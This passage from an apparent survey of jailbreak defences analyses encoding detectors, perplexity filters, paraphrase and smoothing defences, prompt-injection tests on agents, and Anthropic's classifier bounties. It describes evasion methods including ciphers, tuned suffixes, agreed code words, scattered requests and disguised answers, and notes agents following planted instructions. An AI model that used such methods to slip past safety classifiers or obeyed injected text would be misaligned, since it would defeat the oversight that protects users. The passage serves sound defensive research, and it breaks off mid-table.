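
If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, a single check wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless requests, and ten checks together flag about 9,550. Even if the ten checks caught all 100 harmful requests, only about one in 97 flagged requests would be harmful.

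Real checks aren't independent, because they run on versions of the same text. If all ten always made mistakes on the same inputs, the total error rate would stay at 1%, and it can't exceed 10% however their mistakes overlap. CASCADE's rule engine compares 93 patterns with four views of each input, making 372 comparisons, but it flagged only about 6% of harmless texts. Most patterns presumably almost never match harmless text, and the four views are often nearly identical.

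A defender could make each check flag fewer inputs. To keep the share of harmless inputs flagged at 1% across ten independent checks, each check could flag only about 0.1% of them, and would then miss more harmful inputs. The defender would miss fewer by instead discarding unreadable versions before classifying anything. An ordinary English question turns to gibberish under every letter shift, so only the original would need a check.

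Yang and colleagues' results support this. They combined each guard's block rate and false-alarm rate into one score. Working back from that score gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for Llama Guard, with or without the decoding layer. Their harmless prompts were all plain text, so the decoders rarely added anything. The rate could be quite different for harmless messages that contain encoded text.

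### Blocking the disguise itself

Some defences check only whether the text looks encoded, without trying to decode it, so they can catch a cipher that no decoder on the list can undo. Claude 3 Haiku in effect did this as a guard in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where it rejected almost every encoded message, whether harmful or harmless.

Ordinary guards don't seem to block a request just because of its disguised format. Zhang and colleagues found hardly any cases in which either of their guards blocked a disguised request without also showing internal signs of recognising its content. This finding depends on their detector, and it is weak evidence about ciphers because the guards blocked almost no enciphered requests. A defender who wants to block the format will generally need a separate test for it.

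Honest people use encodings too. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs risky uses of an encoding with harmless ones, such as decoding a Base64 message that contains only "Hello World", or asking why a space appears as "%20" in a web address. A filter for strange-looking text can't tell the two apart. *ClawGuard* (2026) is a defence for AI agents that run commands on a computer. When a command shows clear signs of obfuscation, the agent has to ask its user for approval instead of blocking it outright. This works if someone else planted the command, but an attacker who is also the user would approve it.

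The test for encoded text that needs the least computation uses a step every language model already performs, which is splitting text into tokens. A *tokenizer* does this with a vocabulary that its makers built by repeatedly merging the symbols that most often occur together in a large sample. A common word usually becomes one token. A word in cipher hardly ever appeared in the sample, so the tokenizer splits it into short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, used this difference to build a filter that blocks a text when its average number of characters per token is too low.

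The example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the plain passage into 128 tokens and a letter-shifted version of the same length into 294.

plain: 613 / 128 ≈ 4.79 characters per token

encoded: 613 / 294 ≈ 2.09 characters per token

The best threshold for this tokenizer was 2.92, so the plain passage gets through and the encoded one doesn't.

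Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on nearly 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections, in plain form and in five encodings: Base64, binary, a letter shift, reversed text and letters swapped for similar-looking digits or symbols. The filter separated plain from encoded prompts with 99.1% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on the encoding and on which of four widely used tokenizers was used.

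With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings. If the filter caught virtually every encoded prompt and the errors were the same few plain prompts each time, it wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the plain ones. That rate is low for a test that needs almost no compute, but it would still mean wrongly flagging about 8,000 of every million harmless requests. The researchers chose each threshold on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, so the rate on new English prompts may be a little higher.

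A larger problem is text that isn't ordinary English. Zychlinski and Kainan found that the filter confused Chinese and Arabic with encoded text, so they added a second tokenizer, from the older model GPT-2, which splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. The three-character greeting 你好吗 becomes six tokens. Each token decoded alone gives at least one character, so the decoded pieces together are at least twice as long as the original. For text in the Latin alphabet, they are exactly as long as the original.

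This identifies Chinese and Arabic, but it doesn't show how to detect a cipher written in those scripts, which the researchers didn't test. The second tokenizer also can't help with languages such as Zulu or Swahili, which use the Latin alphabet. Tokenizers trained mostly on other languages may well split Zulu or Swahili text into short pieces, bringing it close to the threshold.

The study has no separate results for computer code or names, either. Long serial numbers, chemical formulas, unusual surnames and compressed program code probably all have few characters per token. A few of them would barely change the average of a long English message, but the filter would also miss a short encoded passage for the same reason. If a prompt has 100 tokens of plain text at 4.79 characters each and 20 encoded tokens at 2.09, its average is 4.34, well above the threshold. At those rates, about 69%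 of the tokens would have to be encoded before the average fell below the threshold.

Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest a sliding window that measures only a few tokens at a time. Because a five-token window is so short, it can detect an encoded word in a long message, but it may also flag a serial number. A 500-token prompt contains 496 such windows, and each one could raise a false alarm.

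### Why perplexity filters do worse

An older way to detect strange text is to measure its *perplexity*, which is how badly a language model predicts it. For a text of t tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. A perplexity filter blocks texts above a chosen threshold.

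Yang and colleagues included a perplexity filter in their comparison. It caught only about 29% of the jailbreak prompts, and its combined score implies that it wrongly flagged about 27% of the harmless ones. They set its threshold in the usual way, which is meant to keep false alarms to around 1% on a sample of harmless prompts. The harmless test prompts may have been less predictable than that sample. Most of the jailbreak methods used readable English, which gives a perplexity filter little to detect.

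Zychlinski and Kainan's comparison is a fairer test of perplexity because it used only encoded text. They measured perplexity with three small language models. Perplexity alone didn't clearly separate plain prompts from encoded ones, but combining it with characters per token did. Perplexity alone may have fallen short because some encoded text is repetitive, as with Zhu and colleagues' longest disguises. A model can often predict the next symbol in binary text, but a tokenizer still cuts the text into short pieces.

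Perplexity also requires running a language model on every input, whereas calculating characters per token takes only a division. For common ciphers in English, the simpler measure is more accurate too.

### Guards trained on disguised text

Developers can also train a guard on disguised text so that it learns to read it. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small guard with 0.6 billion parameters this way, in Russian and English. They applied eight transformations to both harmful and harmless examples so that the guard couldn't simply learn to block all disguised text, a shortcut that Yang and colleagues' training allowed.

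The researchers then put each of about 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests through eight transformations, five from the training data and three that were new to the guard.

| Transformation | In training data | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Symbols inserted | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
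| Symbols replaced | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| All lower case | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Informal rewriting | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |

The guard missed more than twice as many harmful requests with informal rewriting, the only new transformation that changed the wording, as with any other transformation. It did best on a transformation that it hadn't seen in training, but this doesn't show that training on a transformation makes little difference. Lower case barely changes how a request looks, and text in capitals resembles the random capitals in training.

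Wrong-keyboard text, which appears when someone types Russian with the keyboard set to English, gives better evidence of how narrowly such a guard learns. The Russian word for bread, "хлеб", becomes "[kt,". An early version of the training data used that mapping, but the test left five Russian letters unchanged, so the same word became "хktб". The guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests in that form. After the team made the two mappings match and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. Both changes contributed to the improvement. In a separate experiment on an earlier version, removing the keyboard examples from training raised the share of missed requests from 35.7% to 62.6%.

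A program can undo some of these disguises before the guard reads the text, so the guard doesn't need training on them. HiveTraceGuard-Pro has no such canonicalization step. With random capitals, it missed 13.6% of harmful requests and flagged 19.3% of harmless ones, even though its training data included more than 6,000 examples of such text. One line of code could convert the text to lower case first. The guard would then receive the same text as in the all-lower-case test, where it missed 4.6% of harmful requests and flagged 3.3% of harmless ones.

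Through six rounds of added data and one change to the training method, Oblakov and colleagues also repeatedly found that catching more disguised harmful requests meant blocking more disguised harmless ones, and that blocking fewer harmless ones meant missing more harmful ones. They couldn't tell whether the data or the guard's small size was responsible. Their comparison with other guards suggests that size matters. Across the eight transformations, the versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters missed 21%, 18% and 15% of harmful requests, and flagged 12%, 4% and 5% of harmless ones. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed slightly fewer harmful requests than the 8-billion version, at 13%, but flagged far more harmless ones, also 13%. The 8-billion version took about ten times as long to respond.

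Oblakov and colleagues wrote the Russian test themselves and used it during development, which probably makes their guard look better than it is. A stronger test of generalisation would hold back many substantial transformations, not just one. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) does this by putting the same examples into 73 natural and cipher languages and training its guard on only half of those languages, leaving the rest for testing.

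### Disguises that leave nothing to decode

None of these tests included an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and designs the input to get past it. Yang and colleagues' decoder was tested on the three encodings it was built to undo, and the HiveTraceGuard-Pro test used transformations fixed in advance. An attacker who knew which disguises a defence covers would choose a different one, so the block rates apply only to attackers who use well-known disguises.

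A user and a model can agree on a code during their conversation. For example, a user might write that "parcel" will mean a rye loaf and "post office" an oven, and then ask, "How long should the parcel stay in the post office?" The question is already plain English, so every step of canonicalization leaves it unchanged, and its characters per token are normal. To understand it, a guard must see the earlier message and recognize that it defines a code. Even a guard as capable as the model it protects may fail to do this, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed most of Huang and colleagues' attacks when it guarded a copy of itself.

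The meaning may also be split across several fields or messages. The payment scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* caught only some of the identifiers split across fields, and the suggested remedy was to join the fragments before scanning. A guard can join the messages in a conversation in the same way if it stores them. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's tests covered one message at a time, and CASCADE's audit left out earlier messages. Joining fragments within a conversation doesn't help against Glukhov and colleagues' mosaic prompts, which arrive in separate conversations.

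Decoding can't reach readable rewordings either. A canonicalizer would return the earlier question about "dark northern bread" unchanged, because it contains nothing to decode.

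## Tests of defences that reword the request

A *paraphrase defence* uses a language model to reword every input before it reaches the target model or the classifier. Unlike a decoder, it doesn't need a list of known disguises. The theory is that a disguise depends on its exact wording and an ordinary request doesn't. "How long should I bake a rye loaf in a hot oven?" should get the same answer if it is reworded as "What is the baking time for a rye loaf in a hot oven?"

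In tests, the theory held up well against strings of characters that a program had tuned to prevent refusals, but much worse against disguises that a person could read.

### What a paraphraser does with disguised text

Suppose the paraphraser receives the question about the loaf with each letter shifted forward by one, so that it begins "Ipx mpoh tipvme J cblf". It could respond in at least four ways.

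| Paraphraser's output | Effect on an attack | Effect on an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| The same cipher text | None | None |
| "What is the baking time for a rye loaf?" | The model sees a plain request, which it is more likely to refuse | A normal answer, though this version has lost the hot oven |
| "Tell me about a ship called Ipx" | The model can't tell what the attacker wants | A useless answer |
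| A refusal | The attack stops | A wrongful refusal |

The defence works as expected in theory only when the paraphraser restates the request plainly. Garbling the request also stops attacks, but it gives honest users worse answers, and a test that counts only attacks won't show which of the two happened. A paraphraser weaker than the target model will tend to copy or garble whatever it can't decode, so it matters here too that the two models are about equally capable.

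Restating a disguised request in plain language can even help the attacker, if the target model couldn't have understood the original. In Maddula's tests, Mistral 7B's main protection was its failure to read encoded requests, and a paraphraser that decoded them would have removed that protection.

### Suffixes tuned by a program

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) was one of the best-known automated attacks of 2023. It leaves the harmful request in plain language and adds a *suffix*, a string that looks like gibberish, to make a refusal less likely. A program repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix and keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

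In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase each prompt in at most 100 tokens, then gave the target model only the paraphrase. In their printed examples, the paraphrase kept the request and dropped the adversarial suffix.

They also tried *retokenization*, which splits the same text into different tokens. If the tokenizer skips some of its usual merges at random, "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". The table shows how often three small open models gave harmful answers. The last column gives the results with 40% of merges skipped.

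| Model | Plain request | With suffix | Suffix, paraphrased | Suffix, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca 7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | n/a |

Paraphrasing returned Vicuna and Guanaco almost exactly to the rates at which they complied with plain requests. It could hardly lower those rates further, because the model still receives a plain harmful request, which it may or may not refuse. Alpaca rarely refused anything, so removing the suffix made little difference. Its rate dropped slightly because GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes declined to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

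Retokenization was less effective, and it raised Vicuna's rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse harmful text only when the tokenizer splits it in the usual way. If so, this is another case of refusal training failing to cover an unfamiliar form.

Paraphrasing and retokenization both made answers to harmless instructions worse. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, paraphrasing lowered scores by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes answered the instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna responded to that answer by thanking the user for the information. A current paraphraser would probably make that mistake less often. Retokenization lowered Vicuna's win rate from 54.4% to 47.6%.

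Paraphrasing can also weaken attacks that don't use a gibberish suffix. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) tested paraphrasing on prompts that were about as predictable to a language model as ordinary questions. The attack success rate fell for every target model, with the largest drop on Llama 2 70B, from 75% to 24%.

### Voting over altered copies

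A single rewording may leave a disguise intact, so *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) alters several copies of each prompt and takes a vote. It randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy, so one copy might ask about "a rye loxf in a hot ov3n". The model answers every copy, a judge marks each answer as harmful or not, and the user gets a randomly chosen answer from the majority group.

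If altering one copy defeats the attack with probability α, the vote defeats it with probability

P = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 to N

for an even number of copies, with ties going to the defence. With ten copies, the results are as follows.

| One altered copy defeats the attack | The vote defeats the attack |
|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 99.4% |
| 50% | 62.3% |
| 30% | 15.0% |

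Taking a majority vote over ten altered copies of a request amplifies the effect of a single alteration. A fragile attack almost never succeeds, but an attack that survives 70% of alterations survives 85% of votes. A disguise that tolerates typing errors is therefore more likely to succeed against ten copies than against one.

In the experiments, GCG worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2 when there was no defence. When the defence used more than six copies of the prompt and randomly replaced characters in them, GCG worked less than 1% of the time on both models. But the defence cut the success rate of PAIR, which rewords requests in readable English, by only about half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

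GPT-3.5 was an exception, since PAIR's success there fell by a factor of 29. The formula suggests the underlying difference may have been smaller than it looks. If every prompt had the same α, then with ten copies, an α of 45% would halve PAIR's success and an α of 72% would reduce it by a factor of 29.

The defence made the model somewhat less accurate on harmless requests. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3%. Each question has two options, so the model lost about a quarter of its margin over guessing. Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoids such losses on another test by having the model answer the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. But under that rule, as described, the model would also answer an attack after refusing its altered copies, so it's unclear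 why the variant remained secure.

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, replaced the random typing errors with seven changes meant to preserve meaning: correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, swapping in synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. A small network learns which changes suit each input, and is rewarded when the model refuses attacks and answers legitimate questions correctly. They report better protection against the GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN attacks than earlier defences gave.

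The paper's examples show why different attacks call for different changes to the request. Correcting the spelling changes most of a gibberish suffix but little of a well-written story built around a harmful request. Summarising the request may remove the story, although the summary in the printed example removed only part of it.

The examples also show harmless requests losing their meaning when reworded. One was for a film review in English, all in lower case. The past-tense version began with "Wrote" instead of "Write", and the summary left out the instruction to use English. The past tense is an odd choice for a defence, given that it worked well as an attack in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests later that year.

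### Inferring the request from the answer

In *backtranslation*, which Yihan Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, the target model first answers the user's prompt. If it doesn't refuse, a language model that sees only this answer, not the prompt, writes the request that probably led to it. If the target model refuses this inferred request, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer.

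If an answer gives baking times for rye bread, the defence can infer a plain question about baking rye bread, whether the user asked in cipher, in Zulu or in verse. The attacker chooses every word of the prompt but has much less control over the words of the answer. Honest users also avoid most of the damage from paraphrasing, because the model answers their original wording. The defence harms them only when the inferred request sounds worse than the real one.

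The method works only if the target model would refuse the plain request. It also needs a readable answer, so it fails when the target model replies in cipher, unless the second model can decode the reply. If the answer covers only one harmless-looking part of a larger task, the question reconstructed from it would also be harmless.

### Results from 2026

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording on AI agents that carry out software tasks. The attacks were prompt injections hidden in files and other text that the agent reads, so the user is the victim, not the attacker. In the rewording condition, the agent's own model rewrote this text as neutral information before the agent read it. The model had to remove anything that looked like a command but keep code, file paths, structured data and numbers unchanged. The table gives averages over five models, on tasks chosen because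 agents were especially vulnerable to attack on them.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Safety classifier (Llama Guard or Qwen Guard) | about 44% |
| Rewording | 41.9% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 25.7% |
| Repeated reminders to follow only the user's task | 14.3% |

Nguyen and colleagues also report that rewording increased attack success by 2.5 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points on Qwen2.5-14B. These increases may be an artefact of which tasks were tested. For these two models, the rewording test covered seven tasks, while the comparison without a defence seems to have covered ten. Those seven tasks had an average attack success rate of 43% across the whole benchmark, against 37% for all ten. That difference alone could explain both increases, so rewording may work slightly better than the table suggests.

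Rewording would still be a weak defence in this setting. Most of the planted instructions describe an action, so their effect doesn't depend on particular words. Even a rewrite that removes the commanding tone may leave a statement that the project requires the action. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that GPT-5, which wasn't part of the rewording test, often treated planted instructions as legitimate steps in its task, a mistake that a neutral tone wouldn't correct.

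*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) returned to changing characters, but with one fixed rule instead of random changes and a vote. The rule, evolved by a search program, inserts punctuation at certain points in every prompt. The researchers tested it on 33 open models and 22 types of jailbreak, scoring each answer from 0 (no help) to 10 (full compliance). The most common score for jailbreak prompts fell from 10 to 2, while the average score for answers to honest questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. Some attacks still got fully harmful answers.

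This scoring counts a confused reply as a success for the defence, so the results don't show whether the model refused a request or failed to understand it. The benign questions were short and asked one at a time, and a few stray punctuation marks do the least harm in that setting.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 defences and many combinations of them. (Their CASCADE is unrelated to the system that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited.) SmoothLLM was the only one that altered the user's own words. It wasn't tested against attacks, because Luo and Han kept only the four defences of its type that did the least damage to ordinary answers. The worst of those four lowered quality by 16.3%, so SmoothLLM presumably did more damage. They didn't test paraphrasing or backtranslation.

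The other defences of that type add text to the prompt, which can easily break a tuned suffix. On GPT-3.5, a reminder to behave responsibly cut the success rate of DSN, a suffix attack, from 94% to 3%. The same reminder cut the success rate of SequentialBreak, which embeds the request in a longer readable scenario, only from 100% to 98%. The reminder was less effective against DSN on Vicuna, where the attack still worked 59% of the time.

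Luo and Han's recommended combinations rely mainly on guards. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two small input guards reduced attack success by an average of 85%. But ReNeLLM, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request, still worked on 57% of requests, down from 92%. A combination that also checked the model's answers cut this to 6%. The two combinations used different input guards, so the comparison isn't exact, but it supports the idea behind backtranslation that an answer can reveal what a reworded request hides. The combination that checked answers wrongly blocked 7.2% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.2% for the two input guards alone.

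### Attackers who know about the rewording

Jain and colleagues attacked their own defence, using Llama 2 7B as the paraphraser and assuming full access to it. They searched for an input that would make the paraphraser return a chosen string of ten tokens, and found one. An attacker could in principle use such an input to get a working suffix past the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues expected this to be much harder without access to the paraphraser's internals, but they didn't test it.

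Robey and colleagues tuned suffixes against an approximation of SmoothLLM and found them no more effective than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence about adaptive attackers in general, because the test limited attackers to suffixes. Someone who knows that a system scrambles characters can write readable text instead, and PAIR, which writes such text, did far better than GCG against SmoothLLM without being adapted to it.

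An attacker can also search by trial and error, treating the paraphraser and the target model as one system and keeping prompts that get a harmful answer. This requires no access to the internals of either. Random rewording slows the search, since a prompt that worked once may fail the next time.

*D-Judge* also interferes with the search, but by rewording the model's answers so that the attacker's automated judge misjudges the attack's progress. It cut the success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-message attack, from 72.2% to 17.0%, even when the attacker warned the judge about rewritten answers. The drop was smaller, from 73.0% to 30.8%, when the attacker kept searching after the judge had given its top score. Because the rewritten answers are meant to keep their meaning, they might not mislead a human reader as easily.

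An attacker's rewording can also make an attack easier to detect. One part of *GuardrailAgent* (2026) compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks. When the researchers used synonyms to make prompts look less like the stored ones, more prompts got past that comparison, but the system as a whole detected more of them than before.

None of the 2026 tests of reworded inputs included an attacker who had adapted to the rewording. Nguyen and colleagues fixed their attacks in advance, Luo and Han chose theirs by how well they worked on undefended models, and Reš and colleagues say they make no claim about attackers who know their rule. The reported reductions probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker.

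### Delay, price and exact text

A paraphraser has to rewrite the whole prompt before the target model can start. At 100 tokens a second, rewriting a 10,000-token document would take 100 seconds. With voting over ten copies, Ji and colleagues' method needs about 30 model calls instead of one (ten rewrites, ten answers and ten verdicts). The copies can run in parallel, so the delay grows less than the number of calls. A guard only has to return a verdict, and one of Luo and Han's combinations of input and output guards added just 0.48 seconds.

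Some requests can't be reworded without losing information the model needs. If a user writes, "Correct the spelling in 'I baked a rie loaf'", a paraphraser may fix the spelling first and leave the model nothing to correct. A program may stop working if the paraphraser renames one variable, and a lawyer asking about a contract needs the model to see the clause's exact wording. Average scores on general instructions can hide these failures.

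A defender can exempt code and quotations from rewording, as Nguyen and colleagues did with code, but an attacker can then hide a harmful request in the exempted text. CodeAttack, one of the attacks in Luo and Han's comparison, presents a harmful request as a piece of code to complete. With up to 36 attempts per request and no defence, it worked on 97% of requests to GPT-4o and 24% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. A paraphraser that never changes code would presumably let many of these attacks through.

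Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector finds suspicious. An honest user whose prompt is wrongly flagged would then get a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. Most users would be unaffected, but the defence would miss any disguised request that the detector missed.

### Whether the need to be understood helps

According to *DoubtProbe* (2026), an attacker's prompt must get past the defence while keeping enough of its harmful intent to produce a harmful answer. Rewording the prompt exploits this only if it removes the disguise before it destroys the meaning.

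Tuned suffixes break first because they carry none of the request's meaning. Random typing errors should stop some ciphers but not others. In Base64, "rye loaf" is "cnllIGxvYWY=", and inserting one letter at the front makes a standard decoder produce only unreadable bytes. In a letter shift, the same words are "szf mpbg", and adding a letter to make "szkf mpbg" gives "ryje loaf" when decoded, which is still readable. A model that is good at guessing through errors will decode more of the damaged text.

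In a readable disguise, the same words hide the request and convey it. An attacker who wants the model to understand reliably will prefer wording that stays clear after small changes, which also helps the request survive a defender's paraphrase.

If the target model can understand a request, a paraphraser of similar ability can too, and could state it plainly. Whether it does so depends on its instructions. A paraphraser told to preserve everything will keep the story around a harmful request. Li and colleagues' small model kept only the words that express what the user wants, and it stopped nearly all the jailbreaks in their test.

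Paraphrasing works only if the text states the request. For example, "When should the dark northern bread come out of the heat?" doesn't mention rye, so a paraphraser can only guess that rye is meant. If the guess is wrong, an honest baker who meant pumpernickel gets the baking time for a different loaf.

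## Evidence from deployed safeguards

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack the classifiers around its Claude models, so its results cover adaptive attackers, whom most tests of decoding and rewording leave out. These classifiers are language models that judge a request as written, including any obfuscation, without decoding or rewording it first.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that permit some subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbid others, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote examples of both kinds. The researchers then translated and reworded the examples and applied known jailbreaks to them, so the training data contained the same meaning in many forms.

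One classifier checked the user's input. Another checked only the model's answer and estimated, after every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it could stop the answer partway. Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code, or to get an answer that nobody could understand without seeing the question, regardless of the message being disguised.

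In the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a successful report. A language model graded each answer by how many details it shared with an unprotected model's answer. None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with at least half of those details.

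That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it wasn't a product anyone could have sold.

The attackers' prompts are evidence of meaning drift. When Sharma and colleagues gave a random sample of them to a model with no refusal training, it produced harmful answers only about 16% of the time. They think the attackers had often changed what a question asked to get it past the safeguards. Refusal training lowered the rate to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. Some of the prompts were probably early experiments, so 16% isn't a reliable measure of how often the model could recover the original question. But the best-scoring reports had the same problem. Most of them either reworded the question until it looked innocent or produced very long answers that scored well by including many details. Sharma and colleagues believe the scoring greatly overstated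 how useful many of these answers were.

A second version used smaller classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with rules about chemical weapons. The researchers tested it on 5,681 automated attacks that used methods and disguises absent from the training data. They kept only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from an unrestricted model, so the disguised requests were still understandable to that model. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and the system used 23.7% more computing power.

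This is better evidence of generalisation than the small Russian guard provided, since that guard struggled with the one unfamiliar disguise that changed the wording. Size may be part of the reason, as Sharma and colleagues found in a separate comparison that larger input classifiers had a smaller gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. However, the 5,681 attacks were fixed in advance, so although some had been designed to beat classifiers, nobody could adjust them after a failure. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bounty had found one universal jailbreak for the first-generation system.

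### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified two weaknesses in the first design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through a long harmless text and have the model put them together. The attacker could also get the model to disguise its answer, such as by giving chemicals harmless names.

The earlier code, in which "parcel" means a rye loaf and "post office" means an oven, shows why a disguised answer is a problem for a classifier that sees only the answer. The model might reply, "Leave the parcel in the post office for forty minutes," which reads as strange advice about mail. A more capable classifier would do no better, because the definitions aren't in the text it receives. A classifier that also sees the question has the information it needs to work out that the subject is baking.

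Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an *exchange classifier*. It checks the question alone, then checks the answer together with the question, in batches of tokens as the model writes. This should also help with scattered requests, since the model often reassembles the pieces at the start of its answer. The existing input classifier could serve as the exchange classifier without special training. A capable classifier can check some disguised answers, such as those in Base64, without the question because they contain everything needed to decode them.

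Disguising both the request and the answer made responses much less accurate, at least with the models of 2025. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on harmless questions from GPQA Diamond, using two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other, which are jailbreak taxes of 56% and 34%. Guessing on this four-option test gives 25%, so the more damaging attack removed about 85% of the model's margin over chance. The researchers were still worried, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that people could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

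They then ran bounties on four designs. The table counts "high-risk" attacks, those that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
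| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier seems to halve the rate of high-risk attacks, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, but the counts are tiny. At the old rate, testers would find about four such attacks in 226,000 attempts on average, and they would find two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The three designs that read both sides of the exchange together had 8 attacks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If each attempt were independent, chance would produce a gap that large in the expected direction less than 5% of the time. Reading both sides together therefore probably helps, though the protected models also differed, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the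 tests.

The two-stage design saves money by having a small classifier check every exchange and pass about 10% to a larger one. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for it, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty turns up a universal jailbreak therefore depends a good deal on who takes part.

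In the production version, the first check is a *linear probe*, which estimates harm from a weighted sum of the target model's internal activity. The model already computes that activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final verdict combines the two scores. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system would increase the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4 by about 1%.

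The probe moves a safeguard towards capability parity with little extra compute. It uses the target model's internal representation of the request, so a disguise can't exploit a gap in reading ability between the probe and the target model. Ball and colleagues had argued from their theorems that defenders need this kind of access. On roughly 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 held attack success to about 1.4%, almost as low as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe made different mistakes. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often. It can only detect harm that appears in the target model's activations, and that signal may be late or weak when the text is hard to read, as it was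 with Song and colleagues' blurred images.

Anthropic describes the production version's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the two rates were measured under different rules and on different traffic samples. The drop is about a third when compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the first design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The 0.05% comes from a month of running the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, which would make the rate of false refusals lower than 0.05%. Scientists probably face more false refusals than the average suggests, since Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that false alarms increased more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

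### Evasion plotted against lost capability

The bounties counted successful attacks but did not measure how much each disguise reduced the model's ability. Zhu and colleagues measured both evasion and capability loss for their 28 jailbreaks. To measure the evasion rate, they applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts, collected replies from three protected models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6), and ran each question and answer through Anthropic's latest live classifier. They calculated capability loss from the harmless science tests they had already run.

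| Jailbreak | Evasion rate | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|
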